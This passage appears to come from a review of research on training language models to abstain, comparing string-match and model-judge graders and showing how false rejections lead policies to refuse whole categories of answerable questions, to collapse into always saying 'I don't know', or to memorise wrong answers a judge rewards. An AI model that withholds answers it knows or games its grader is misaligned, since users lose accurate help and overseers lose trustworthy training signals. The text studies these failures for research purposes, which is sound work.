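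A model judge can do better if its instructions define the categories. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about features added to the video game *Minecraft* after the cut-off date of the documents supplied. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but a Qwen model replied that the item didn't exist and so would provide zero. Thakur and colleagues classify this as a premise denial, not an abstention, because the model had no grounds for the claim.

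Thakur and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of three people on 96% of 70 responses. Most disagreements involved a reply that admitted ignorance and then denied the question's premise. Without retrieved documents, turning on reasoning mode significantly reduced correct abstentions in 8 of 13 models, mainly because the models denied the premise instead. The results on reasoning changed when Thakur and colleagues counted premise denials as abstentions.

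Other judges may be less accurate. Pan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to grade responses on AbstentionBench, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. They report that the benchmark's developers had measured the model's accuracy at 82.3% against human labels.

Training setups usually avoid most of the difficulty by specifying the exact wording the model should use. TruthRL prompts the model to put "I don't know" in a box like any other final answer. An and Xu have the model always write an answer, followed by "sure" or "unsure" between tags, and they treat "unsure" as an abstention.

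### String matching as the reward

Wei and colleagues trained one model with a judge's verdicts and another with string matching. They report a truthfulness score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, along with the percentage of wrong answers. Adding the two gives the accuracy, and the remaining responses are abstentions:

| Reward during training | Truthfulness | Wrong | Correct | Abstained |
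|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 5.3 | 43.5% | 48.8% | 7.7% |
| string match | −3.6 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| model judge | 37.2 | 19.4% | 56.6% | 24.0% |

The paper doesn't name the dataset for this comparison, but the judge's figures match those for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with retrieved pages, so the first row gives that model's results before training. A model that could answer about half of the questions ended up answering none correctly. Two other judges gave the model trained with a judge truthfulness scores of 35.6 and 39.7, so its gains don't seem to come from fooling one judge.

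Wei and colleagues explain that the model's answers rarely matched the reference answers word for word. One CRAG reference is a full sentence saying that the singer Lizzo has never won the Grammy for Album of the Year, though she has been nominated twice. The model answered 0, which the judge accepted but a string match would reject. In theory, once a grader rejects more than half of correct answers, abstaining always has the higher expected reward under TruthRL's reward scheme. Wei and colleagues don't report the rejection rate, so we can't check whether it was that high. Some references were probably short enough to match, but the model stopped giving correct answers to those questions too.

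Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured the rejection rate as well as its effect. In 814 training runs, they taught Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or abstain. Each run used GRPO with a fairly strong KL penalty for 120 steps on 750 questions from TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open. They then tested the trained model on about 750 other questions from the same source. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know".

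They compared these graders:

- a string match, which accepts an answer if it equals or contains a reference answer
- five reference-free judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters
- one of those judges, Qwen3.5-9B, with the reference answer in its prompt
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, without the reference answer
- the policy's own most common answer before training
- artificial graders with errors placed by hand.

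In the evaluation, an answer counted as correct if it passed the string match or if Sonnet, this time shown the reference answer, accepted it. People agreed with 93% of Sonnet's verdicts in a sample.

By this standard, the string match rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers on NQ-open, compared with 4% to 13% on the other two datasets. Llama trained with it abstained on 70% of new NQ-open questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. The scores below are the average reward on new NQ-open questions under corrected verdicts, multiplied by 100, so a model that always abstains gets 50:

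| Grader during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 50.7 | 61.1 |
| string match | 55.1 (four of six runs excluded) | 59.8 |
| Qwen judge with reference | 61.3 (one of two runs excluded) | 65.1 |
| Sonnet without reference | 60.5 | 65.2 |

The excluded runs abstained on every question. The string match and the Qwen judge given the reference answer used the same questions and references, so the 5.3-point gap for Llama comes from how they compared answers. Sonnet also helped decide which answers counted as correct, which may favor the runs it trained.

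In theory, if a grader rejects 38% of correct answers at random and accepts no wrong ones, the policy should answer only when its probability of being correct is at least 0.81. This fits Llama's frequent abstentions, but it doesn't fully explain why most Qwen runs collapsed into always abstaining, because the policy should still answer questions it is nearly sure of. One possible reason is that Qwen gets only about 40% of NQ-open questions right. If a policy can't yet tell which ones it knows, it earns more reward by always abstaining, even with a perfect grader, and string matching increases that advantage. Once all eight responses to a question are "I don't know", the group provides no training signal toward answering. One of the two runs with the reference-based judge also collapsed, so string matching isn't the only cause.

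### Judges that don't see the reference answer

A reference-free judge assesses only one answer, so its errors are not about whether two answers are the same. These judges can still be used to test the predicted threshold over a wide range of error rates, because each one outputs a probability and Yue and Vance varied the cut-off. Besides the default of 0.5, they tried a cut-off at which the judge accepts as many answers as the string match does, and stricter ones at which it accepts 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers.

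The table shows results for the Qwen judge on PopQA. The fifth column applies the formula from the theory section to the judge's error rates, with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining:

| Cut-off | Policy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Answering should pay if p is above | Abstained on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | Llama | 13% | 49% | 0.03 | 1% |
| default | Qwen | 10% | 33% | 0.30 | 7% |
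| same as string match | Llama | 26% | 18% | 0.57 | 26% |
| accepts 50% | Qwen | 28% | 5% | 0.67 | 42% |
| accepts 50% | Llama | 42% | 6% | 0.85 | 48% |
| accepts 35% | Qwen | 47% | 2% | 0.94 | 63% |
| accepts 35% | Llama | 56% | 2% | never | 61% |

For each policy, abstention rises with the predicted threshold. Training with a lenient judge leads the policy to guess, as the theory predicts. The last row doesn't fit the theory, because the judge rejected more than half of the correct answers but Llama still answered 39% of the questions, nearly all of them correctly.

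The formula assumes random errors, but the judge's errors depended on the question. Averaged over the judges, 87% of the variation in verdicts at the strictest cut-off was between questions rather than between different answers to the same question. A policy could therefore earn rewards by continuing to answer the kinds of questions on which the judge accepted its answers.

### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

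The judges' stricter cut-offs affected some kinds of questions much more than others. One kind asks for the capital of a state that no longer exists, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia. Llama's 750 training questions from PopQA included 17 of these, and it answered 12 correctly. At the 35% cut-off, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers. The strictness of the cut-off was at least part of the reason. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 for the Roman Republic, but at this cut-off it accepted only answers above 0.98.

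To test what the policy had learned, Yue and Vance asked for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it abstained on 98% of those 187 and 1% of the present-day ones. With the other three judges tested on these questions, Llama abstained on 89% to 94% of the former capitals. Qwen abstained on 53% to 82%, depending on the judge. A grader that rejected correct answers at random led to about as many abstentions overall, but with it Llama abstained on 50% of the former capitals and Qwen on 19%.

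To test whether the verdicts on those 12 answers caused the loss, Yue and Vance removed the judge from training. They built a grader that rejected the same training answers as the Mistral judge, then set its verdicts on the 12 by hand and left the rest alone:

| Rejected, out of 12 correct answers | Former capitals Llama refused | Former capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
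| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs, which sometimes differed a lot (9% and 54% for Llama with none rejected). A second test used a more lenient grader, with three runs for each version. Llama abstained on 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and on 90% when it rejected them all. Rejecting them raised the share of correct training answers that the grader rejected only from 29% to 31%, which moves the predicted threshold from 0.36 to 0.38. The model abstained on 8% of ordinary new questions in one version and 6% in the other, so a developer watching only the overall abstention rate would have missed the problem.

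The threshold works better when applied to the whole category. Llama answered 12 of the 17 former-state questions correctly, but the first grader rejected 4 of those answers, along with nearly all wrong answers. In total, it accepted 8 of the 17, or 47%. If the policy treats former states as a single kind of question, it gets slightly more reward for abstaining on all of them than for answering. This is similar to the theory section's conclusion about a checker that can't read intervals.

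Answering or refusing by category also explains why the policies were more extreme than their judges. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former capitals that a strict judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. The OLMo judge at a lenient cut-off rejected 44% of the former capitals that Llama knew, but the policies trained with it refused only 7%. A category-wide threshold is only a rough guide, however. When Yue and Vance predicted refusals from expected reward alone, the predictions did not explain the differences between judges.

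Combining judges didn't help. A majority vote of all five, set to be equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers and caused the policies to lose 85% to 95% of the former capitals. The judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

There was a similar loss in a second category. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", policies trained by strict judges withheld 83% of the answers that Llama had been sure of before training, compared with 42% for policies trained with random rejections and 3% for those trained with the string match. Across all kinds of questions, though, the policies trained by strict judges withheld about as many known answers as those trained with random rejections, so the judges changed which answers the policies withheld.

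The hand-set verdicts show that the source of the errors doesn't matter much, so an answer checker that rejects most correct answers of one kind should teach the same refusal as a judge that rejects them. The string match on NQ-open made the policies reluctant to answer in general, because its false rejections were spread over all kinds of questions. When a judge was shown the reference answer, neither policy refused any questions about capitals at the default cut-off. But when Yue and Vance made that judge as strict as the others, the policies again learned to refuse the kinds of questions where it rejected answers.

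### Verdicts that don't carry over

A judge's verdicts on individual answers had little effect on how the policy answered new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on its rewards 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the policy had memorized which wrong answers earned a reward. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. However, a grader's preference for a form of answer did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The trigger phrases in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues carried over in much the same way.

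Correct verdicts carried over just as poorly. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule for the untrained model. The rule sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they agreed least, at the same rate as the trained policy. Policies trained with string matching scored 0.8 points below this rule on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and those trained with the reference-based judge 1.0 above, though neither gain was statistically clear. Training mostly taught the policy to do in one attempt what the untrained model could do with 32 samples. This saves computation, but even training with an excellent grader corrected only about one new answer in a hundred.

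### The refused answers are still there

A trained model that abstains may have forgotten the answer or may only have stopped giving it. Yue and Vance distinguished these cases by blocking the first token of "I don't know" as the model wrote its reply. If the model refused in another way, they blocked that too, for up to five rounds.

Llama then gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused to answer about, and Qwen for 90%. Most of these answers were the same ones the models had given before training. People using the models normally still can't get these answers, but a developer could probably restore them without teaching the models the facts again.

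The four Qwen runs that collapsed under string matching did worse. When forced to answer NQ-open questions, they matched the reference 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model, and nearly half of the attempts ended without an answer. False rejections can therefore reduce a model's ability to answer as well as how often it attempts to.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

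If a grader's knowledge barely carries over to new questions, a policy might do as well without an outside grader. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, the majority answer became the reference for training; otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

Averaged over two models and three datasets, this method scored 0.2 points below the string match (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). None of the 18 runs collapsed. On NQ-open it scored higher than the string match for both models (57.7 for Qwen and 60.9 for Llama), perhaps because the stored answers were in the model's own words, so differences from the official wording no longer mattered. The policies refused 9% to 11% of the former capitals. This method fixes its majority answers at the start, unlike TTRL, which updates them during training. The policy therefore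 can't raise its reward by drifting toward a shared wrong answer.

It failed in one of the six cases, Qwen on TriviaQA. Qwen was overconfident there, and its answers were right at least half the time only when 29 or more of the 32 samples agreed. The cut-off of 20 rewarded many wrong answers, so the score was 3.4 points below the string match. A stricter cut-off fixed this, but choosing one requires some labeled questions. The reference-based judge was also still better, by 3.1 points on average.

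Deciding whether the samples agree raises the grouping problem again. Yue and Vance put two answers together if they were equal or if one contained the other as whole words. If 18 samples were "George Orwell" and 14 were "Eric Arthur Blair", neither group would reach 20, and training would reward "I don't know" although all 32 were right. The rule can also group different answers together, since "Roosevelt" matches both "Theodore Roosevelt" and "Franklin Roosevelt".

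For each question, An and Xu have the policy generate ten answers and mark each one "sure" or "unsure". They then group the answers by meaning, using the same entailment test as semantic entropy. The policy receives a reward for marking an answer "sure" if its group has five or more answers, or "unsure" if the group is smaller. It receives a separate reward for answers that match the reference in meaning.

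Without that second reward, the policy abstained on almost every question. The groups came from the policy's current answers, so the policy could earn the full confidence reward by writing ten different wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". Yue and Vance's policies couldn't do this because their groups came from the untrained model.

With both rewards, the method carried over to new subjects better than R-Tuning. An and Xu's main score combines how well a model answers the questions it knew before training and how well it abstains on the others, and 100 is perfect. After training on Pararel, these were the scores for Llama-3-8B:

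| Training method | Pararel | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 |
| fine-tuning on semantic entropy labels | 76.6 | 47.7 |
| reinforcement learning on the same labels | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| reward for each answer's group | 74.3 | 70.8 |

The second and third methods give each question a single label, known or unknown, based on the semantic entropy of its sampled answers. Switching from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning produced much of the gain on TriviaQA, and rewarding each answer separately added 5.8 points.

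A false split can make this reward favor "unsure" on answers that are mostly correct. Suppose seven of ten answers are correct, four with "George Orwell" and three with "Eric Arthur Blair", and the entailment classifier doesn't recognize that the two names refer to the same person. Both groups are smaller than five, so all seven correct answers earn more when the policy marks them "unsure". The accuracy reward can't correct this, since it is the same whether the policy writes "sure" or "unsure".

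### How far the results reach

These training comparisons all use questions with short factual answers, and most use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yue and Vance repeated their main measurements on three smaller models in 446 more runs and found the same spread of refusals, but weaker. Some settings had only two runs, and runs with the same grader could differ widely. For example, individual Llama runs refused between 10% and 68% of the questions about former capitals with the Qwen judge at the cut-off where it accepted as many answers as the string match.

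Training with a KL penalty changed 8% to 17% of the answers to new questions, compared with 22% to 94% without it. In two Llama runs without the penalty and with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by about half. The finding that refused answers remain available may therefore not hold for training that lets the policy move further from the original model.

Yue and Vance looked for the same effect in open-ended requests. They had two judges score untrained models' responses to 1,200 harmless requests in ten categories. The judges' rejections were spread fairly evenly, so no category stood out as one a policy might learn to refuse. Yue and Vance didn't train a model on this task.
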